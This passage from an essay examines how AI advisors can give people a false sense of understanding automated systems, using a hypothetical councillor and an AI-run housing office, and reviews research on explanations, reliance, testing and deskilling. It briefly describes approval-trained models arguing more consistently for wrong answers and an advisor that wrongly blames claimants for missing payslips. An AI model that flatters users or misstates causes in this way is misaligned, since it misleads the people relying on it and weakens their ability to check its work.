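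People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that a missing fact is easy to notice. Someone who can't name the capital of Mongolia realises it immediately, but someone who doesn't know how a zip works can still picture one and use it every day. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace the hard question of how the parts produce the behaviour with the easier one of how to operate the device. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

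The housing office is a mechanism too, and the councillor has dealt with it for years. She knows how people apply, what the letters look like and whom to ring. She would probably rate her understanding of it fairly highly before her advisor explained anything, so the advisor's explanation may seem to fill in the last few details.

### When clarity ends the search

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021) that people treat the feeling of clarity, of things falling into place, as a sign that they have thought enough about a question. They need some rough sign because they can't think about every question indefinitely. The feeling is a sensible rule of thumb, because real understanding often brings it. But anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop inquiring too early. Nguyen thinks conspiracy theories work this way,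 as do bureaucratic scores that reduce a complicated situation to one number.

An AI advisor can make people feel they understand something without anyone intending it. A caseworker who only half knows why the office refused a claim usually hesitates or says she would have to ask the payments team. A chatbot can sound equally confident about a cause it found in the logs and one it guessed from the refusal letter, unless its developers have trained it to mark the difference. It also tends to answer the whole question in order, leaving no obvious gap to prompt another question. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the result as a loss of difficulty signals. People normally start checking when something is hard to follow, and instant, fluent answers remove that prompt, especially for novices. Approval training can remove another prompt,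 inconsistency. Wen and colleagues found that it made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) uses the term "interpretive appearance" for the gap between how finished a text looks and how much of the work behind it readers can trace. Polish in a human report used to be some evidence of work because it took time to produce, but an AI can polish a guess in seconds.

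In a 2024 *Nature* article, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised similar worries about scientists who rely on AI. They expect some to believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. Others may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test, or forget that an AI tool has a standpoint. The councillor could make the last two mistakes as easily as the first. If her advisor lists four causes for the rise in refusals, she may assume there are no others and forget that the city chose the advisor. Their article is an argument, and Messeri and Crockett didn't measure how often scientists make these mistakes.

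Understanding can be incomplete without being an illusion. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that all explanations are incomplete, and argues that scientists who treat them as provisional are more aware of the limits of what they know. A councillor with a simplified picture of the housing office has an illusion of understanding only if she thinks the picture is complete.

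### One AI explaining another

Before chatbots became common, experiments found that explanations of AI systems could make people overestimate how well they understood those systems. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues ran supervised sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107. They showed participants a model's individual decisions and how far each input had pushed the result up or down. Participants with no technical background tried to work out from these cases how the model behaved in general, and they felt less sure that they understood it after the researchers tested them.

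*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice what a system can't do. The system answered questions about pictures and explained its answers, but in some trials it received a black-and-white version of the picture, which made questions about colour hard to answer. The explanations didn't help people detect this limitation, and they made the system seem more competent whether or not it was.

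Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran the closest experiment to the councillor's situation in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain a model's predictions, about matters such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants had several more paragraphs to read but spent only about 5% longer on the page, a difference that was not statistically significant.

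Nobody tested whether the participants understood the models any better. They may have, since such charts are hard to read and the people with the least experience of explanation tools gained most. But the rise in felt understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. Truss and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that one caused the other. If felt understanding did cause the rise in trust, an explanation that only made people feel they understood would earn nearly as much trust as one that taught them something. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) had already raised the possibility that more explanatory material makes a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding or performance.

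The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also favoured trust. It had to present the charts as decision support and include any accuracy gains reported in the original research. Its explanation of the circuit-board chart therefore ended with the finding that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to use the chart, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. A supplier that writes the instructions for a city's advisor could ask for the same kind of ending.

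### Felt understanding and test scores

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared people's perceived and actual understanding. Their 85 participants, mostly students, asked a chatbot about an academic concept for six to eight minutes, rated their understanding out of 5, and wrote an answer that a researcher graded out of 3. One group, using a standard assistant that gave a single comprehensive answer, rated their understanding 4.65 and scored 1.90. Another group, whose assistant asked them to explain each answer back in their own words, rated theirs 4.32 and scored 2.36.

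When both measures are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated itself 91 and scored 63, while the second rated itself 83 and scored 79. The conversion is crude because a self-rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular grade. The differences in scores on this task were not statistically significant. On the other task, a logic puzzle about weighing coins, the standard assistant's users scored 1.40 out of 4, the lowest of the four groups. Every group had some kind of AI, so the experiment can't show whether the standard assistant was worse than no assistant.

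In "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people ChatGPT and 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants got about three more right than people in an earlier sample who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results. So the councillor might well write a better motion with an advisor than without one, but still have a poor idea of how good it was.

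Other experiments found no such overconfidence. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Most participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, either from an AI's answers or from ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. The AI users wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found that advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

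The difference remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when both used Google and only one group got its AI summary, so web users finding more information doesn't fully explain it. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, attributes the difference to effort, because people who have to open pages, compare them and put the pieces together remember a fuller picture. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and a claimant whose rent is at stake may try harder.

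In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people learned something with or without AI and predicted their scores on a final test. The AI users felt that they had learned less, which is the opposite of an illusion of understanding. Both groups slightly underestimated their scores, by 0.53 of a question with ordinary AI help and 0.93 without AI, and the difference was not significant.

The results may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Fernandes's participants judged finished work that an AI had helped them with, so they could easily take credit for the AI's share. Eleftheriou's participants rated "understanding", which is a vague term. The people in *Designing Against Deskilling* had to predict a score, which may have made them imagine the questions and notice what they couldn't answer. If so, the councillor's sense that she has understood is least reliable when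 nobody has asked her anything specific.

Knowing that one's understanding is shallow doesn't necessarily help, though. In another of their experiments, Melumad and Yun added live web links to the AI's answers. The participants still learned less than people who used standard Google, because once they had a summary, they weren't motivated to read the sources. Nguyen's worry therefore applies even to people who know how shallow their understanding is. The councillor may know that she has only the gist and still stop there because her question seems to have an answer.

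### What summaries leave out

Readers miss some things because the AI summary left them out. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, that ratio would mean about 35% of the AI summaries did.

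The change can be as small as a verb's tense. Suppose the city's caseworkers report that back pay caused errors in 11 of the 200 claims they sampled from December. A summary might turn this into "back pay causes errors in about 5% of claims." The councillor can't tell from the summary that the finding covers only December, and employers may pay more late wages in autumn than in summer. Newer models may do better than the ones Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but readers would have the same trouble spotting the remaining mistakes.

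*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI's summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues think the summaries left out details that good comprehension requires. The survey also mentions research in which ChatGPT's simplified texts improved students' reading comprehension. The findings are compatible because a simpler version helps readers who would have struggled with the original, while readers who could have managed it lose whatever the AI cut. A summary of the benefit rules may therefore help the warehouse worker but leave a councillor with ten years on the housing committee worse off.

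In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions. Broadcasters compete with AI for audiences, so they have some stake in the result, and companies have since replaced the models involved. But someone who asked one of those assistants about the news would almost always have got an answer, and could not have judged from its tone whether it was among the 45%.

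### When AI explanations do teach

AI can also raise tested knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials, with 955 students, of learning aids built on language models. Students who used them scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. But results varied widely between trials. The reviewers estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* cites four other meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. In one of them, the gains in students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile than the gains in knowledge.

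How the AI teaches seems to matter a lot. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had instructed the tutor to guide students one step at a time.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey who were practising maths. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse in an exam taken without it. They didn't think they had learned any less. The other version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to write. Students who used it did even better in practice, and did about as well in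 the exam as students without AI. Questions about the erosion of expertise include whether such losses last and whether they affect people who already have a skill.

Guided hints also did best in Eleftheriou's coin puzzle, where their users were the only group to score significantly higher than those with the standard assistant. The hint assistant ignored direct requests for the answer and nudged people towards the next step. Most of its users never pressed the "hint" or "solution" buttons, so it rarely gave extra help on request. A third design challenged users with counterarguments and optional quizzes, but users answered only about 0.8 of the roughly 2.5 quizzes they saw per task. Optional exercises, like the web links that Melumad and Yun's participants ignored, help mainly the people who choose to use them. This suggests that a city that wants its councillors to learn from an advisor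 should make the effort part of how the advisor normally works.

These designs have a commercial drawback. Participants who had to explain things back did well, but they rated their understanding lowest of the groups with the redesigned assistants, and Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel slow. A company that trains its advisor on users' approval has a reason to prefer the standard assistant, whose users felt best about their own understanding. The study was small, recruited some participants through personal networks, and didn't test what people remembered later. The redesigned assistants also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes, so it isn't certain that the hints and the explaining back made the difference.

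Few people need this for everything they ask. The warehouse worker wants her money, and she would be infuriated if her advisor made her work out the three-month average before telling her how to appeal. The effort is worth more to the councillor. Her advisor could describe the tenant who got his back pay in August, ask her what the office will decide and why, and show her where her reasoning went wrong.

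In the tutoring studies, though, people had settled the right answers in advance. Kestin's tutor worked from the instructors' solutions, and Bastani's used hints and common mistakes that teachers had supplied. Nobody has settled the right answers for the housing office. If the councillor's advisor treats averaging deposits as the normal way to work out income, it will correct her when she objects. After a few sessions, she may be able to explain without hesitation why £1,900 is the right figure.

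## How can one test whether people helped by AI understand an automated system?

To test whether a councillor understands the housing office, someone has to ask her questions she could get wrong. Explaining without hesitation why £1,900 is the right figure would impress most committees, but it would not be enough to show that she understands the office.

The easiest test is to ask people how well they think they understand the system. Their answers might predict whether they will speak up in committee, but they are a poor guide to what people know, because felt understanding differs from tested understanding. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how clear it seems to people, from its utility, or whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. Self-ratings mostly measure plausibility.

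Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates rate explanations of a model's decisions from 1 to 7, then predict what the model would do on a slightly changed case. The ratings did not indicate how accurately the students predicted. For decisions about film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anything from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2 in the chance of predicting correctly.

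### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers call a system simulatable if people can predict its behaviour. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the system's decision. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case the system has already decided and predicts what it would have decided if some details had been different.

Hase and Bansal used both the forward and counterfactual tests on two models. One classified film reviews as favourable or not, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, which isolated the effect of the explanations. Before seeing explanations, students were right about 70% of the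 time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test, compared with 50% for guessing.

Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists the few factors that weighed most in a decision, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points. Showing the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. An explanation that combined the other four kinds earned some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. The study was small, so it could have missed modest effects.

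The results depend heavily on which cases the test uses. If the housing office follows its written policy on 90% of claims, a councillor who applies the policy by hand will predict 90% of its decisions without knowing anything about the agents. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by choosing cases so that the model was wrong half the time. A test for the councillor would need many claims where the agents depart from the policy.

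Counterfactual questions can reveal a shallower understanding of the same fault. If the warehouse worker's employer had paid the £900 in six instalments of £150, from June to November, only three of them would count, so her average would be £1,750 and the office would pay her. If the employer had paid £300 in each of September, October and November, her average would still be £1,900 and the office would refuse. A councillor who has learned only that back pay leads to refusals would predict a refusal in both cases and be wrong about the first.

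A person tested on whether she can predict a system's output should have a calculator, because otherwise a low score might only mean that she is bad at mental arithmetic. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input and for a changed version of that input, and found that accuracy fell as the models required more operations.

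*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its behavior. People saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, with and without the robot's explanation. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The explanations improved predictions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the question.

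How much explanations helped also depended on who was predicting. Hong and Roth gave AI judges the same kind of test, and explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge could already predict more of the answers without help. So an advisor that looks very useful when newcomers test it may do much less for an experienced caseworker.

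AI judges cost far less than human volunteers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanations. For example, a judge built on the same model as the housing agents might predict a refusal because it would also average the deposits. Its prediction would not show the city whether its councillors understand the system.

Hong and Roth's robot explained itself, whereas the councillor relies on one AI to explain another. Truss and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol explain other models, but collected only people's ratings. An experiment that used a separate AI advisor and tested whether people could predict the system's behavior would come much closer to her situation.

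Even a well-designed prediction test can mislead, because it makes people pay attention to the AI. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed 183 people photographs of meals and asked whether an AI would judge each meal's fat content to be above a certain level. Another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar photographs or a list of ingredients the AI had recognised.

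People predicting the AI were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the photographs. People making their own decisions preferred the lists, even though when the AI was wrong they were right only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. They rated their understanding about the same for both. The prediction test therefore missed a 15-point difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people with a decision of their own to make didn't bother to examine the lists. Similarly, the councillor will study an explanation carefully if she is being tested on it, but may not when she is busy finishing a motion.

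### Catching mistakes and repairing them

People can predict a system well and still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its formula. Those who saw the formula with two facts were the best at predicting the model's estimates.

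The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. The researchers think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the strange layout.

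In an error-detection test for the housing office, the councillor would review a stack of files, and the testers would count both the wrong and the correct decisions she flags. If they counted only the wrong ones, she could get a perfect score by flagging every file. Choosing the proportion of wrong decisions is harder. If half are wrong, she will check more carefully than she would at work, but if one in ten is wrong, as in the real office, she has to read 200 files to see 20 errors.

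None of these experiments asked people to repair anything. Chacón Sartori's language models sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly and then failed to fix it, and people may do the same. The city could test this by asking councillors to choose between the repair that works, assigning each payment to the month in which the person earned it, and weaker ones such as a higher limit or an average over six months instead of three. It could then run each change on a copy of the agents with 1,000 past claims and count the remaining wrong decisions. Someone who had learned only the warehouse worker's case might well choose the six-month average, because it would bring her average down to £1,750 and get her paid, but the office would still misjudge people with larger sums of back pay.

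If a councillor is tested with her AI advisor beside her, her score may reflect the advisor's ability rather than her own. Testing her without it shows how much she can do herself. In Bastani's study, maths students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students who practised without one, but worse in the exam, where neither group had it. A fair test would let the councillor keep her notes, the policy, the files and a calculator, so that it didn't become a test of memory. One could object that councillors will normally have their advisors, but her score without the advisor still matters because she has to rely on her own understanding of the office to notice when the advisor is wrong.

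### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Another line of research measures appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on it. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, but people can score well on that by obeying good advice without understanding it.

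Suppose two councillors each judge 100 claims with help from an advisor that is right on 80 of them. Without it, each would be right on 70. One councillor always adopts the advisor's answer, and the other changes her mind only when the advice convinces her.

| Situation | Claims | Obedient councillor ends up right | Checking councillor ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was right, and so is the advisor | 56 | 56 | 56 |
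| She was wrong, the advisor is right | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| She was right, the advisor is wrong | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Both are wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both councillors score 80%, but they respond differently to advice. When they start out wrong and the advice is correct, the obedient councillor always switches, while the checking councillor switches in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they start out right and the advice is wrong, the obedient councillor never resists it, while the checking councillor resists in 12 of 14 cases (86%). If an update makes the advisor right on only 60 of the 100 claims and neither councillor changes her habits, the obedient councillor's score falls to 60% and the checking councillor's only to 75%.

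Both rates are needed, because someone who rejects all advice also rejects all the wrong advice. Researchers also have to record what people think before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first answer already matches the advice. In the example, that excludes 62 of the 100 claims.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's may also change the result. In one of their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. A test that asks councillors to answer first may therefore overstate how well they resist bad advice in their ordinary work, when nobody asks them to do this.

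Explanations don't reliably help people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the factors behind the advice. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the advice was presented. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong, which improves the overall score as long as most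 of the advice is right.

Good scores on both rates don't prove understanding. A councillor might notice that her advisor's wrong answers tend to be vague, and reject vague answers without learning anything about housing benefit. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, who had no stake in the subject.

### A test for the housing office

The following experiment and its scores are invented. The city makes a test copy of its agents with two faults. One is the averaging of back pay. The testers plant the other, which makes the agents count a person's wages twice if their employer changes its payroll software. They also plant a mistake in the advisor. It explains the averaging correctly, but when the agents have counted wages twice, it says the claimant failed to send a payslip.

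The testers recruit 150 councillors and officials from other towns and randomly divide them into three groups of 50. Everyone spends an afternoon studying 60 past decisions, along with the policy and the claimants' bank statements. One group has no advisor, and another has the advisor all afternoon and during the test. The last group studies with the advisor and loses it before the test, but keeps its notes. In the test, the agents decide half the claims wrongly, and each of the two faults causes half of the errors.

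| Measure | No advisor | Advisor throughout | Advisor withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding, out of 7 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Predicts the agents' decision | 58% | 84% | 63% |
| Says whether a change would reverse the decision | 55% | 80% | 59% |
| Flags errors caused by averaging | 30% | 75% | 48% |
| Flags errors caused by double counting | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Flags correct decisions by mistake | 12% | 10% | 12% |
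| Picks the repair that fixes the averaging | 28% | 66% | 40% |

The advisor could have produced all of the 26-point gain in prediction between the first two columns by answering for people. Comparing people who never had the advisor with people who lost it is more informative. Those who lost it did only 5 points better, so 21 of the 26 points disappeared with the advisor. People's confidence hardly changed when they lost it, falling from 5.6 to 5.4.

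If individual scores typically vary by 12 points around their group's average, chance would produce a difference of about 12 × √(2/50) = 2.4 points between two groups of 50. A gain of 5 points is about twice that, so it is probably real but small. The result for repairs is less certain because each person chose only once. The difference between 40% and 28% is 20 people compared with 14, which could easily be due to chance.

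The advisor taught people something about averaging. After losing it, they still flagged 48% of averaging errors, compared with 30% for people who had studied alone. On double counting they did much worse, flagging 12% against 30%. The advisor had told them that the claimant failed to send a payslip, which made these refusals look justified, and they still believed this after the advisor was gone. Since the two faults are equally common in the test, they caught (48 + 12)/2 = 30% of the errors overall, the same as people who had studied alone.

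If averaging caused nine errors in ten at the real office, people using the advisor would catch about 44% of the errors, and the advisor would be worth having. Without the planted mistake in the advisor, the testers would have seen only its benefits. They would also have to tell the volunteers about the mistake afterwards, or some volunteers would look for missing payslips at home.

### Where the tests run out

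The testers know the answers in this experiment because they chose the faults. If the city had held such a test before anyone noticed the averaging, it would have planted other faults, and every councillor could have passed without knowing about back pay. Nobody has an answer key for the institution as a whole. A panel of experienced officials could agree on why refusals are rising, but if they had used the same advisor, people would score well for agreeing with the advisor.

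A score also applies to only one version of the system. A councillor who predicted the agents well in March may predict them badly in June because the supplier has updated the model. She might do worse than a newcomer, who has nothing to unlearn. The city could repeat a short test after every update, or change a rule in the test copy without warning and count how many claims the agents process before she notices. Noticing a change is arguably a more useful skill than predicting what the agents do, since they will keep changing.

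Scores would also become a worse measure of understanding once someone's money depended on them. If the city paid the advisor's supplier according to how well councillors did, the supplier would have a reason to coach them on the kinds of claim that appear in the test. The firm that runs the agents could raise the scores too, by changing the rules. It might simplify them, which would be welcome, or it might refuse everyone who had received any back pay, which would be easy to predict but even more unfair.

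Measuring understanding across a whole society is harder still. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how complex legislation is, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it. They also suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and its role in writing policy. These would show how much work AI had taken over, which is related to how well people understand it but isn't the same thing. They acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference point for judging how well those systems serve people.

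In 2014 Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ranked the titles of the United States Code by complexity, based on their structure, their language and how much they referred to one another. But a short, clear law could require an office to refuse any claim that its model rates as ineligible. Such a law would score as simple, although nobody could predict from it who would be paid.

A more direct indicator would be a test like the housing one, given every few years to a random sample of councillors and officials across a country, much as the PISA study tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. No government appears to run such a test.

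## Does reliance on AI erode the expertise needed to judge it?

Someone who knows the right answers has to write such a test. In the housing office, that means caseworkers who can work out a claim by hand, which they learned to do on the kind of claims the agents now decide. If cities stop training caseworkers, they may lose the people who can tell whether an AI is right.

### Which expert to believe

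The councillor's advisor might blame back pay for the rise in refusals while the city's advisor blames higher wages. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. He thinks Hardwig was too gloomy in calling a layperson's trust in experts blind, and he considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

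A novice can check some of an expert's premises. The councillor can look at a payslip, but she can't tell whether a statistical correction for the time of year was right. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how the argument goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to a quick, smooth delivery, because well-coached witnesses have that too. Chatbots are all fluent and can produce a rebuttal to almost anything, so the councillor learns little from their fluency or their rebuttals unless she can check what they say.

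Agreement between experts counts as evidence only if they reached it at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so asking a follower adds nothing to asking the guru. A second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the warehouse worker thinks her refusal was equally likely to be correct or mistaken, and her chatbot approves 90% of correct refusals and 30% of mistaken ones, its approval raises the odds that she was correct from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. She then asks a second chatbot, which agrees with the first. If it would agree 80% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, the odds stay at 3:1. If it would agree 80% of the time when the first was right and 40% when it was wrong, the odds double to 6:1, or about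 86%. AI models often make the same mistakes, so her situation may well be closer to the first case.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument doesn't hold in general. Even if Coady is right, a user can't tell how much evidence a second chatbot's agreement adds just by counting the chatbots that agree.

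Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with its holder. An AI's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score. A caseworker who has passed an exam on benefit law can almost certainly read a payslip, but an AI's abilities are less even, so we can infer less from its score about how well it would do the rest of the job.

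Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The councillor can find out who pays for the city's advisor. But Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because outsiders then have no unbiased expert to compare with the others. Chatbots could share such a bias if every developer trains them on users' approval.

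Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have expertise, even if nobody else understands the method. An advisor's monthly forecasts of refusals would be a record of this kind, though after a model update the record would belong partly to a different advisor.

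A proven expert can also vouch for others, so one good track record can support trust in many people. For example, the councillor can't check the advisor's answers, but she could come to trust it because the caseworkers, who have shown that they can work out claims, have compared its answers with their own.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks what happens when outsiders cannot link a field's expertise to results they can check. He calls a field obvious if ordinary people can see whether its experts succeed. A novice can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely fall down. Other fields are subtle, such as number theory, where a good proof looks like gibberish to most of us. Particle physics is subtle too, but nuclear engineers depend on it and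 outsiders can see that their reactors work, so the physicists inherit some trust. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, and suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. He also describes a more moderate case, the "cognitive swamp", where tests exist but outsiders struggle to use them, as in high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

Some questions about the housing office are easier to check than others. Anyone with the payslip and the policy can see that the warehouse worker should have got her money. The reasons for the rise in refusals are harder to check, and there may be no way to check whether the income limit is fair. Caseworkers make it possible for the councillor to judge many of these questions, and if they go, more of the office's work will become hard for the councillor to check.

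Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on a "cognitive island", a subject in which it takes expertise to recognize an expert. Someone with fairly good judgment can still pick a good advisor. But someone with bad judgment will tend to pick a bad one, who makes the judgment worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or malice. For example, a councillor who learned from her advisor that averaging deposits is normal would have an honest reason to distrust any rival advisor that objected to it.

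### Losing a skill

The clearest sign so far that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones (Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The fall of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, but the study did not assign AI at random, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

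In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
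| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last columns. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but almost none of the gain remained once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. So the loss might be real but temporary. They also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, although doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

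I don't take the Norwegian result as proof of safety. The statistical range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. On present evidence, a modest loss of skill during heavy use seems plausible, but nobody has shown a lasting loss.

### Never acquiring it

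Trainees have no skill to lose, but AI can still harm them by taking over the practice through which they learn. The Turkish students who did worse in an exam after practising maths with an ordinary chatbot are one example. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults on a task closer to their jobs, asking 52 mostly junior software developers to write two features with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the correct code if asked.

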